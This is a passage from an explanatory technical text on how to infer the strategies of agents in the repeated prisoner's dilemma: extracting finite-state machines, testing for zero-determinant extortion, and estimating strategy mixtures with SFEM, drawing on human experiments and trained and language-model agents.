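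Yet most of these strategies played like simple ones. Romero and Rosokha ran each strategy against 100 random sequences of partner moves and grouped those that behaved alike. About 75% fell into groups centred on tit-for-tat, grim trigger, AllD or a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. SFEM gave similar proportions when applied to the moves alone.

The long rules still had a large effect on cooperation. When the researchers simulated games between the participants' full strategies, cooperation fell from 69% in the first four rounds to 54% in the last four. Without the rules longer than one round, it fell only to 66%. In another simulation, they gave artificial players standard strategies and a 5% error rate, then added a rule to defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation. When every player used the rule, cooperation dropped from 51% to 35%. The estimated share of tit-for-tat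 players stayed at 30%, and the other shares barely changed. SFEM counted the new defections as errors, which raised its estimated error rate from 5% to 9%.

A finite-state machine can represent tit-for-tat with the added defection using only four states, three to count rounds of cooperation and one to defect. Against a partner that always cooperates, the strategy repeats the sequence C, C, C, D. The machine shows this fixed cycle, while the strategy's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation, 2/3, does not.

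### Learning a machine by asking

An analyst who can run the agent can test rare situations directly instead of waiting for them to come up. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a machine through two kinds of query. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define both for sets of strings. Applied to a game, a membership query checks whether the agent cooperates after a given sequence of partner moves. The analyst answers it by restarting the agent and playing that sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a complete proposed machine matches the agent. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence after which the machine and the agent make different moves.

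L* records the answers in a table with one row per sequence. *Learning Automata* (2024) describes the two checks L* makes before proposing a machine. First, extending a listed sequence by one move must always lead to a row already in the table. Second, if two sequences have identical rows, their rows must still match when both are extended by the same move. Each distinct row then becomes a state.

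Suppose the agent plays tit-for-two-tats. L* first learns that it opens with C and cooperates after a single C or a single D, so it proposes AllC. The counterexample is DD, after which the agent defects. L* adds D and DD to its table. The agent cooperates both at the start and after D, but one more defection from the partner separates the two cases, so L* adds a column for it:

| Partner's moves so far | Agent's next move | Agent's next move after one more D |
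|---|---|---|
| None | C | C |
| D | C | D |
| DD | D | D |

The three rows are the three states of tit-for-two-tats. L* has recovered the machine exactly, using 11 sequences and two equivalence queries.

The equivalence query is the weak point in practice, because nobody has the true machine to compare with. The experimenter can only test the proposed machine on many more sequences and report how often it agrees with the agent. If an agent defects only after one particular sequence of 20 partner moves, finding that exception could take about a million tests. Basic L* also requires one fixed answer to each query. With a language model that samples its moves, the experimenter would have to repeat each query and decide how to treat mixed answers.

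A player can't restart its opponent in the middle of a game. Carmel and Markovitch developed an algorithm for this situation in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996). Their agent infers a machine from the opponent's responses during play, then works out the best strategy against that machine. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they tested this kind of agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it outperformed both fixed strategies and reinforcement learners. Deliberate exploration improved its results significantly.

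An agent can do well with an inaccurate model of its opponent. If the game is long enough, an agent that mistakes grim trigger for tit-for-tat will cooperate throughout and earn as much as one that identifies grim trigger correctly. It could discover the mistake only by defecting, which would end the opponent's cooperation for good.

### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

If the analyst has the network itself, they can also work from its hidden state, which is a list of continuous numbers. Koul and colleagues convert this list into discrete states with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. They restrict the code to a few discrete values and insert the autoencoder into the trained policy, which then acts on the rebuilt hidden state. The rebuilding is imperfect, so the analyst can retrain the modified policy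 to imitate the original.

The next step is to run the modified policy and log what it does. In the version described in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), each log entry contains the current code, the action, the next observation and the next code. Every distinct code becomes a state, and the logged changes between codes become transitions. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically. Koul and colleagues also had to compress the observations, because their agents played Atari games. Observations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are already discrete, so they don't need this compression.

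In most cases the discretised policies scored about as well in their games as the originals, and game score was the main measure of fidelity. The machines also showed how the policies used memory. The Pong policy made no meaningful use of it, while some others relied on memory alone and ignored the screen. In a repeated game, an agent that relied on memory alone would be easy to spot, because each state of its machine would lead to the same next state whether the partner cooperated or defected.

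*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) objects to the merging step because it can combine states that have different meanings in the policy. For example, a network might keep separate codes for "the partner has always cooperated" and "the partner has made up for an old defection". If it plays the same way from both, the smallest machine merges them into one state. That machine predicts the moves correctly but omits the network's distinction between the two histories.

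Scores in a repeated game are a poor test of whether a machine matches the network, because a grim trigger network and an AllC machine earn the same with a cooperative partner. Comparing their moves against new partners that mix cooperation and defection is more informative. The runs used for extraction should also include such partners, since the machine has no transition for a defection that never appears in the log.

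## How can one tell whether an agent is extorting its partner?

An agent can cooperate most of the time and still take the larger share of the gains. Extort-2 cooperates in three out of four rounds with a partner that always cooperates, yet it averages 3.5 points per round to the partner's 2.25. Mutual defection would earn each of them 1 point, so the agent gains 2.5 over that baseline and the partner gains 1.25. In a long game, Extort-2's gain is twice its partner's, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson discovered strategies with this property in 2012 and called them extortionate. A partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's twice as much, so its best response is to cooperate every time.

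An analyst can look for extortion in an agent's cooperation rates or in the payoffs it produces with different partners.

### How four probabilities can fix a payoff ratio

Extortionate strategies are a type of zero-determinant (ZD) strategy, a memory-one strategy that forces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. The name comes from the determinants in Press and Dyson's proof. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a shorter proof without determinants.

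Score each round 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. After CC, the score is expected to change by pCC − 1 in the next round, and after DC by pDC. Now suppose that in all four states this change equals α times the agent's last payoff, plus β times the partner's, plus a constant γ:

| Last round | Expected change | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| CC | pCC − 1 | 3α + 3β + γ |
| CD | pCD − 1 | 5β + γ |
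| DC | pDC | 5α + γ |
| DD | pDD | α + β + γ |

Over a whole game the changes can't add up to more than 1 or less than −1, because the score starts and ends at 0 or 1. The average change per round therefore shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. If sX is the agent's average payoff and sY the partner's, it follows that

α × sX + β × sY + γ = 0

The partner's strategy plays no part in the argument, so the partner can't escape the relation.

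An extortionate strategy sets γ to −(α + β), which makes pDD zero. The relation then becomes

sX − 1 = χ × (sY − 1), where χ = −β/α

The extortion factor χ is the ratio of the agent's gain to the partner's, and the agent extorts if χ is above 1. Knight and colleagues eliminate α and β to get conditions on the probabilities alone. The CD and DC rows now add up to 3(α + β) and the CC row equals 2(α + β), which gives

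pCC = (2(pCD + pDC) + 1)/3

An extortionate strategy must satisfy this equation, have pDD = 0, and have pCD + pDC below 1. Extort-2, with probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), meets all three conditions. It has α = 1/18 and β = −1/9, so χ = 2. An agent that cooperates 25% of the time in every state meets only the last condition. Tit-for-tat is a borderline case because its pCD + pDC is exactly 1. Its χ is 1, so it and its partner gain equally.

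### Measuring how close an agent comes

Rates estimated from play almost never satisfy an exact equation. In the 20-round match against an alternating partner, Extort-2's measured cooperation rates after CC, CD, DC and DD were 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4. An extortioner with those rates after CD and DC would have to cooperate after CC 72% of the time, but the measured rate is 100%. An exact test would therefore miss Extort-2, which is extortionate by design.

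Knight and colleagues instead measure how far the rates are from the nearest point that fits the equations. They first subtract 1 from the CC and CD rates, which gives the vector v = (0, −0.8, 0.375, 0) for this match. (In a 2019 preprint, Knight and colleagues gave the first two entries the opposite sign at one point, which the published version corrects.) They then use least squares to find the α and β that bring (2α + 2β, −α + 4β, 4α − β, 0) closest to v. With the usual payoffs, the solution is

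α = (21a + 4b)/425 and β = (4a + 21b)/425

where a = 2v₁ − v₂ + 4v₃ and b = 2v₁ + 4v₂ − v₃.

For the 20-round match, α is 0.08 and β is −0.155, so χ is about 1.94. The closest point to v is (−0.15, −0.70, 0.475, 0). The differences are 0.15, −0.10, −0.10 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.0425. This sum of squared errors (SSE) measures how badly the extortion equations fit.

The estimate of χ is close to the true value of 2 partly by luck. If the agent had cooperated after two of its five CD rounds instead of one, with the other rates unchanged, the estimate would have been 1.51. Long matches give much more accurate estimates. In a tournament of 204 strategies, Knight and colleagues measured factors of 1.998, 3.002 and 4.000 for three strategies designed to have factors of 2, 3 and 4. They also found that ten rounds were enough to show that one trained strategy was not ZD, while other cases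 needed many more.

### Why both numbers matter, and when they still mislead

The next table applies the formulas to the exact probabilities of several strategies.

| Strategy | Probabilities (CC, CD, DC, DD) | χ | SSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AllD | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.89 | 0.059 |
| AllC | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.06 | 1.235 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 16.00 | 1.235 |
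| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 16.00 | 0.235 |
| Semi-grim | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.78 | 0.025 |

A low SSE alone does not show that an agent is extorting its partner, since AllD's SSE is only slightly larger than the 0.0425 that Extort-2 itself produced in 20 rounds. The equations describe a plane that includes points with a negative χ, and AllD lies near those points. A negative χ means that the partner loses when the agent gains, so the partner has no reason to cooperate. A high χ alone does not show extortion either, since win-stay-lose-shift has a χ of 16 but fits the equations as badly as AllC does.

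Semi-grim is harder to classify. It resembles how people play in laboratory experiments, yet it has a low error and a factor well above 1. The result has some basis, because semi-grim earns 3.5 points against a partner that always cooperates, while the partner earns 2.25. But semi-grim doesn't force that ratio on everyone. Against a partner that always defects, it averages 0.875 points and the partner averages 1.5. An agent that occasionally defects and is slow to resume cooperation can therefore look like an extortioner.

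Training can produce similar cases. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained a memory-one strategy to score well and arrived at (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.121). The formulas give it a factor of 16 and an SSE of 0.068. However, if it opens with cooperation against a partner that always cooperates, both earn 3 points in every round, whereas an extortionate strategy would earn more than this partner. Knight and colleagues propose comparing SSE with a threshold but don't fix one, and these cases suggest that any threshold should be combined with a check on actual payoffs.

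Filling unvisited states with the agent's overall cooperation rate, as Knight and colleagues do, can make the same strategy look different against different partners. True tit-for-tat has an SSE of 0, but its mean SSE in the tournament was 0.773, because it looks like AllC, with an SSE of 1.235, when its partner never defects. It looks almost exactly like AllD against a partner that always defects.

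The procedure can miss extortion even where extortion earns the most. Against a partner that always cooperates, it assigns Extort-2 a cooperation rate of 0.75 after both CD and DD. In a long match, Extort-2's measured factor would then be about 1.2 and its SSE about 0.58, even though its gain is exactly twice its partner's.

### Extortion in a tournament of 204 strategies

Extort-2 and AllD beat most of their opponents in the tournament but finished near the bottom in points:

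| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won | Mutual defection | Median χ | Mean SSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% | 0.06 | 1.057 |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% | 0.06 | 0.773 |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% | 2.005 | 0.019 |
| AllD | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% | −2.89 | 0.059 |

Extort-2 does badly partly because some of its partners don't respond by cooperating. It does worst against a copy of itself, because each copy would need to gain twice as much as the other. That is possible only if neither gains anything, so both end up with 1 point per round. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) also found in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* that ZD strategies typically do poorly in tournaments.

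The top scorers were trained strategies. Harper and colleagues built EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 as a table that lists a move for each combination of the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. They filled in the table with an evolutionary algorithm to maximize its total score against a large collection of strategies. They also trained neural networks, finite-state machines and tables of probabilities as strategies. In their own tournament of 176 strategies, with 200-round matches, trained strategies took the top 11 places. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won about 48 of its 175 matches on average, while an extortioner with a factor of 4 won about 151.

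The best of these strategies never defected first and cooperated with one another, but took advantage of weaker opponents. Knight and colleagues interpret this as selective extortion, because the top scorers had a high SSE against each other and a lower one against weak strategies. However, mutual defection also lowers SSE. An agent that settles into it looks like AllD, with an SSE of about 0.06, and the top scorers often ended up there with the weakest opponents. A low SSE therefore supports the interpretation only in pairings where χ is also above 1.

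People also resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they faced, but they earned less than the generous co-players. Many participants refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own scores but lowered the extortioner's more. An agent may therefore try to extort its partners without raising its average score much.

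### Checking the payoffs directly

An analyst can test directly for a straight-line relation between the two players' payoffs, without estimating cooperation rates. The agent plays many partners, and each match gives one point on a plot, with the partner's average payoff on one axis and the agent's on the other. If the agent is playing a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy, the points fall on a line.

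Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, drew such plots by calculating the payoffs of one fixed strategy against 1,000 random memory-one partners, plus AllC and AllD. The plot for win-stay-lose-shift was a scattered cloud. They also proved that the only memory-one strategies that always produce a line are ZD strategies and unconditional strategies, which cooperate with the same probability in every state.

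AllD also produces a line when the agent's payoff is plotted on the vertical axis against its partner's. If the partner cooperates in a share c of rounds, AllD averages 1 + 4c points and the partner 1 − c, so the line slopes downward. The same is true of every unconditional strategy, because a partner's cooperation always raises such an agent's payoff and lowers the partner's own. An extortioner's line slopes upward, so both players gain when the partner cooperates more. It has slope χ and passes through the point where both earn 1.

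This test doesn't require filling in unvisited states, and it can expose strategies such as semi-grim that favour the agent against some partners but not others. But it needs many long matches with varied partners. If the partners are all similar, their payoffs will be close together, and almost any strategy could appear to fit a line.

### When players misread each other

Mamiya and Ichinose also examined games in which players sometimes misread their partner's move. In their model, each player's payoff depends on its own move and on what it thinks its partner did, so if each player misreads 5% of moves, the expected payoffs for CC, CD, DC and DD become 2.85, 0.15, 4.80 and 1.20 instead of 3, 0, 5 and 1. ZD and unconditional strategies are still the only memory-one strategies that force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, but misreading changes the cooperation probabilities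 a ZD strategy needs to do so.

Extort-2's original probabilities no longer work exactly. After mutual defection, it sometimes registers its partner's move as cooperation and may then cooperate itself. A partner that always defects would average 1.32 points to Extort-2's 1.16, so Extort-2 can now score lower than its partner.

The SSE test works well despite these errors if the rates are accurate. Suppose the analyst records the true moves while Extort-2 acts on its misreadings. Its long-run rates would be about (0.87, 0.52, 0.32, 0.02), which give an SSE of 0.0005 and an estimated factor of 2.20, which is somewhat too high. The analyst would still suspect extortion.

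### Generous strategies

Not all ZD strategies exploit their partners. A generous one measures payoffs from the 3 points that both players earn by cooperating:

sX − 3 = χ × (sY − 3)

When χ is above 1, the agent bears the larger share of any shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff. For example, ZD-GTFT-2 cooperates with probabilities (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) and has a χ of 2. Against a partner that always defects, it averages 0.78 points and the partner averages 1.89. Full cooperation would give each of them 3, so the agent falls short by 2.22 points and the partner by 1.11. ZD-GTFT-2 won none of its matches in the 204-strategy tournament but finished 31st, far above the extortioners.

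The extortion formulas give ZD-GTFT-2 a factor of 0.89, because they measure gains from 1 point instead of losses from 3. Its SSE is 0.066, about the same as AllD's. An analyst who wants to find ZD strategies of every kind can let γ vary, which gives a single condition for the usual payoffs:

2(pCD + pDC − 1) = 3(pCC − 1) + pDD

Extort-2 and ZD-GTFT-2 both enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, but they are easy to distinguish on a payoff plot. Extort-2's line passes through the point where both players earn 1, while ZD-GTFT-2's passes through the point where both earn 3.

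### Claims that trained agents extort

Several recent papers report that agents trained to influence their opponents' learning discover extortion, but their evidence varies in how closely it matches the ZD definition.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained memory-one agents against "naive" learners, which adjust their strategies without accounting for their opponents' possible influence on them. To test for extortion, they then fitted the formula for ZD extortion to the agents' four probabilities. The formula fitted the agents from 64 training runs well and 64 random policies badly.

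Random policies are an easy comparison, though. They cooperate after DD half the time on average, while an extortioner never does, and that difference alone adds 1/3 to their average squared error. The fit does rule out AllD. With the payoffs used in the paper (2, 1, 0 and −1), AllD's squared error can't fall below 0.5 because the formula only allows an extortion factor χ of 1 or more. But tit-for-tat fits perfectly with χ = 1, so a good fit doesn't distinguish extortion from fair reciprocity. Telling them apart also requires the fitted value of χ or the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues report that their agents pushed naive learners into unfair cooperation, which supports the claim of extortion. They didn't expect an exact match, since their agents maximised rewards over the opponent's whole learning period, not just the final payoffs.

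*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* uses a less specific measure. The paper trained a new agent against a frozen one that adapts to its partner during a game, and it calls the result extortion because the new agent earned the larger share of the reward. Many strategies can earn a larger share, including AllD, which outscores any partner that ever cooperates. Testing the trained agent against varied partners would show whether it maintains a fixed, upward-sloping relation between its payoff and theirs.

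The language-model agent in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) exploited its opponent more harshly than a ZD extortioner could. It averaged 3.96 points per round, while its opponent averaged 0.1, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. Under ZD extortion, both players' gains over mutual defection always have the same sign, so one player can't gain while the other loses. The opponent would have done better by defecting in every round.

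## How are mixtures of strategies estimated across many agents?

Researchers usually train an agent several times with different random seeds, and the resulting agents may play different strategies. Inferring each agent's strategy separately works badly when the records of play are short. Economists have the same problem with laboratory subjects, and many use the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which estimates how common each strategy is from all the records together.

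### From matching moves to a likelihood

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used the method on an experiment with 266 people. The six treatments varied the payoff for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48 points) and the chance of another round (1/2 or 3/4).

They chose a short set of candidate strategies in advance: AllD, AllC, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and T2, which answers a defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again. They assumed each person kept the same strategy from game to game. To make this more plausible, they used only games that started after 110 interactions, when behaviour had probably settled.

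To allow for errors, SFEM assumes that a player makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − ε and the other move with probability ε, the tremble. If an agent makes T moves and m of them match strategy k, the probability of its record under that strategy is

P(record | k) = (1 − ε)^m × ε^(T − m)

Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds, its moves match tit-for-tat in 18 of them and AllD in 12, and ε is 0.1. Under tit-for-tat, the probability of this record is 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0015. Under AllD, it is 0.9^12 × 0.1^8, or about 0.000000003. The ratio is 9^6, or about 531,000 to 1. Even if 99% of the population played AllD and 1% played tit-for-tat, the odds would still be more than 5,000 to 1 that this agent plays tit-for-tat.

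The ratio depends heavily on the tremble. At ε = 0.3, the same record gives a ratio of only about 161 to 1 in favour of tit-for-tat. The ratio also does not measure how well the better candidate fits. An agent that matched tit-for-tat 12 times and AllD 6 times would produce the same ratio of 9^6, although tit-for-tat would have predicted only 60% of its moves.

The analyst doesn't know which strategy each agent plays, so the model adds up the possibilities, weighting each strategy by its share π of the population:

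L(agent) = π₁ × P(record | 1) + π₂ × P(record | 2) + …

If the agents are independent, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these sums, one for each agent. The estimates are the shares and the tremble that maximize this product, where the shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.

### Estimating the shares

A common way to find the maximum is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between classifying the agents and updating the shares. Suppose the current guess is that half the agents play tit-for-tat and half play AllD, with a tremble of 0.1. If an agent's moves match tit-for-tat 15 times and AllD 14 times, the odds are 9 to 1 that it plays tit-for-tat, so it counts as 0.9 of a tit-for-tat player and 0.1 of an AllD player. The algorithm calculates these weights for every agent, then sets each strategy's share to its average weight and the tremble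 to the weighted proportion of moves that don't match the strategies. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The mix of strategies in the population therefore affects how much an ambiguous agent counts toward each strategy. If tit-for-tat's share falls to 20%, the same agent counts as only 0.69 of a tit-for-tat player. Backhaus and Breitmoser point out that classifying each subject separately loses this information, because a subject whose play fits grim trigger only slightly better than AllD counts fully as a grim trigger player.

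Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated standard errors by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the original data with replacement, re-estimating the shares each time and measuring how much they vary. Each draw should take a player's whole record, because one player's moves are not independent of each other. These are their estimates for three of the treatments, with standard errors in brackets:

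| Strategy | Chance of another round 1/2, payoff 32 | Chance 3/4, payoff 40 | Chance 3/4, payoff 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 0.92 (0.09) | 0.11 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| AllC | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.09) |
| Grim trigger | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.27 (0.20) | 0.12 (0.20) |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.08 (0.09) | 0.33 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
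| T2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

AllD's share clearly falls, but how the rest divides among the cooperative strategies is uncertain. Grim trigger's estimated share is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with anything from zero to well over half. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that AllD and tit-for-tat account for 80% of the data, and that they could not reject at the 5% level that subjects used only these two strategies. With standard errors this large, however, the test could easily miss a sizeable group of grim trigger players.

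Individual records are ambiguous for the same reason. If every agent cooperates throughout, the likelihood depends only on the combined share of the five cooperative strategies, so any division of that share among them fits equally well. Training more agents that play this way would not show which division is correct.

### Individual errors, random choices and model selection

A shared tremble assumes that all agents are equally error-prone. Suppose one agent matches grim trigger in all 20 rounds and tit-for-tat in 19. If the shared tremble is 0.1, the odds for grim trigger over tit-for-tat are 9 to 1. If this agent errs only once in 1,000 moves, the odds should be 999 to 1.

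In the textbook chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*, Bland gives each person a separate tremble probability between 0 and 0.5, drawn from a distribution that the model also estimates. On Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, this changed no strategy's estimated share by more than four percentage points. The shares could change more in a population of trained agents if some play without error and others choose almost at random.

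Bland's estimates also start from a prior that gives all six strategies the same expected share. This pulls the results towards one-sixth, so AllD's share in the least cooperative treatment is 0.83 instead of 0.92. Comparisons between studies should also account for how each one reports errors. Dal Bó and Fréchette's noise parameter of 0.362 for that treatment corresponds to a tremble of about 6%, not an error rate of 36%, and Bland also finds about 6%.

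SFEM can also include strategies that randomise. The analyst multiplies the probabilities that such a strategy gives to the agent's actual moves, rather than counting matches. Suppose an agent visits CD ten times and DC ten times and cooperates three times after each. A semi-grim strategy that cooperates 30% of the time in both states gives these moves a probability of 0.3^6 × 0.7^14. Grim trigger with a 10% tremble gives them 0.9^14 × 0.1^6, which is about 22 times smaller. A tremble is equally likely in every state, so it can't explain an agent that is predictable after CC and DD but erratic after CD and DC.

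Analysts choose which candidate strategies to keep using BIC or ICL-BIC, a variant that adds a penalty when the model doesn't sort the players into clearly separated groups. But removing candidates can change the meaning of those that remain. In one analysis in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023), a flexible version of grim trigger was estimated to cooperate 24% of the time after any outcome except CC. When two other candidates were dropped, the estimate fell to 2.5%, and only two people were assigned to this strategy both before and after the change.

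The free software package stratEst handles most of these variations. The analyst enters each strategy as a finite-state machine and can fix its trembles and cooperation probabilities or estimate them from the data. The package can also choose a subset of the candidates by BIC, but it can't discover a new machine, because the analyst has to supply the transitions between states. It can simulate play from a known mixture, so the analyst can test SFEM before applying it to real data. If SFEM can't recover the known shares from simulated records of the same length against the same partners, its estimates from the real records won't be reliable either.

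### An example with people and an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used stratEst to study 234 people who played seven repeated games each. Most played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, in one of three groups: no chat, chat before each game, or chat before every round. A fourth group played against other people and chatted before every round. People playing against GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds when they had no chat, 84% when they chatted before each game and 85% when they chatted before every round.

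The table shows the estimated percentage of human players using each strategy. The last row gives the share of rounds that came after someone had defected in the same game. Only those rounds can distinguish between the five candidates other than AllD.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before game | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| AllC | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
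| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| T2 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |
| Tremble | 17 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Rounds after a defection | 47 | 16 | 16 | 29 |

Chat clearly reduced unconditional defection. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people who could chat every round reciprocated with a human partner but cooperated unconditionally with the AI, though the evidence for this is weaker. The difference in the share of tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the 95% interval for the difference in the share of unconditional cooperation runs from −1 to 52 percentage points. When people played with the AI, fewer than one round in six could help distinguish unconditional cooperation from the conditional strategies. Anwar and Georgalos therefore caution that the shares describe play consistent with a strategy, not what people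 would do in situations that rarely arose.

Some of the significance tests also need to be read with care. Without chat, T2's share is 0.000 with a standard error of 0.000, yet the results mark it as significantly different from zero. Standard errors are often unreliable when a share is at the edge of its permitted range, and this one probably is.

The estimates for the AI show that SFEM can report a mixture of strategies for a single agent. The same fixed version of GPT-5.2 played in all three AI treatments, but the estimated shares differed. They were 90% tit-for-tat without chat, 47% tit-for-tat and 43% grim trigger with chat before each game, and 64% tit-for-tat, 23% AllC and 12% win-stay-lose-shift with chat every round. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the variation to the different histories that the model faced, and note that it nearly always opened with cooperation. The chat may also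 have contributed, because it was part of the model's input and could have changed its later moves without changing its opening.

### Do players follow fixed rules or randomise?

The choice of candidate strategies can change the result substantially. Romero and Rosokha describe two earlier analyses of the same treatment from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. One used only deterministic strategies and estimated that 55% of subjects played tit-for-tat. The other allowed randomising strategies and estimated that 90% played semi-grim.

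Backhaus and Breitmoser tried to settle the matter with a test that favoured deterministic strategies. For each of the 32 treatments in their 12 experiments, they fitted nine lists of candidate strategies, all of which included AllD, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Some lists also let players randomise their opening move. They fitted each list under three assumptions about whether players switch strategies between games, then kept the best of the 27 models for each treatment, with no penalty for choosing among so many. Across all the treatments, this allows 27^32, or about 10^46, combinations of models.

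They compared the winning combination with a simple model of three types. One type always defects. The other two play the same semi-grim strategy after the first round but open differently, with "strong" cooperators usually cooperating and "cautious" ones doing so less than half the time. The table gives the ICL-BIC scores, where lower is better:

| Model | First half of sessions | Second half of sessions |
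|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic combination | 24,919 | 22,070 |
| Three types, semi-grim fixed in advance | 24,205 | 21,739 |
| Three types, semi-grim estimated for each treatment | 24,201 | 20,545 |

The fixed version used the rounded semi-grim rates from earlier research (0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1). Its advantage was statistically significant only in the first half of sessions, but the estimated version was better in both halves. The search was less exhaustive than the figure of 10^46 suggests, because it considered the same 27 models each time and few kinds of strategy. In a separate check, strategies with two rounds of memory did not improve the fit enough to justify their complexity.

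When subjects are classified one at a time, the results depend heavily on the list of candidate strategies. When Backhaus and Breitmoser allowed only deterministic strategies, 22% of subjects fitted grim trigger best and 21% fitted tit-for-tat best. After they added the two semi-grim types, those shares fell to 5% and 8%, and 61% of subjects fitted a semi-grim type best.

They also looked at subjects who had reached CD at least five times. All the standard deterministic strategies except AllC defect there, but only 24% of these subjects in the first halves of sessions, and 31% in the second, differed significantly from a coin toss. The test is weak with so few moves. With five visits, someone who meant to defect but erred 10% of the time would differ significantly from a coin toss in only 59% of cases, though that is still well above the observed rates.

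Romero and Rosokha took the more direct approach of having people specify their strategies. In their main experiment, 124 participants set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, using whole percentages, which allowed about 10.5 billion strategies. After the participants had some practice, their strategies played 20 games automatically, and they could then revise them before 20 more.

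In the final games, 67% of the strategies involved some randomisation. Of the 39 deterministic ones, 37 were tit-for-tat, grim trigger or AllD. When participants revised their strategies, 48 reduced the randomness and 24 increased it. A simulation that extended these changes ended with about 90% of strategies close to tit-for-tat, grim trigger or AllD, split almost equally. This extrapolates from one experiment, but it suggests that some of the randomisation was a stage in learning.

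Nobody wrote an exactly semi-grim strategy, and only ten people wrote one that was within 25 percentage points of semi-grim without also qualifying as grim trigger. The most common kind of randomising strategy cooperated more often after DC than after CD, like a noisy tit-for-tat.

Because Romero and Rosokha knew the true strategies, they could test the estimation methods. With a list of 20 deterministic strategies, SFEM correctly identified tit-for-tat, grim trigger and AllD as the most common, but counted many of the noisy tit-for-tat players as ordinary tit-for-tat players. With a list of six flexible strategies from earlier work, it estimated that 35% of players used semi-grim, more than any other strategy.

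Two features of that list explain the error. It left out the opening move, so semi-grim could fit both cooperators and defectors. Semi-grim also matched what most players did after CC and DD, which made up about 80% of the previous rounds, and had a free parameter to fit the rarer CD and DC.

Backhaus and Breitmoser respond that the list lacked many of the true strategies, so the method had to misclassify some players. In their own simulations of deterministic players, the method chose semi-grim in only 1.6% of samples, but this was a favourable test because the list included the true strategies. Their fixed semi-grim model is better evidence, since it includes the opening move and has no free cooperation probabilities.

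The two studies may also measure different things. Romero and Rosokha's participants cooperated 35% of the time after CD when they chose each move themselves, but their final written strategies did so only 12% of the time. People may play more erratically than they plan to, which would explain why semi-grim describes live play well even though nobody writes it as their strategy.

Backhaus and Breitmoser's results give an analyst choosing candidates a strong reason to include strategies that randomise. Romero and Rosokha's results are a reason to include the opening move, to let the cooperation rates after CD and DC differ, and to add strategies with longer memories. In a follow-up experiment that allowed rules of up to eight rounds, one participant's strategy cooperated only after the partner had cooperated twice in a row. It did not randomise, but judged by the last round alone, it appeared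 to cooperate at random 31% of the time after DC.

### When the true strategy is not on the list

SFEM always divides the whole population among the candidates, even if none of them is right. Suppose 100 independently trained agents all play tit-for-two-tats, each for 200 rounds without error against a partner that chooses C or D at random. The candidates are AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift.

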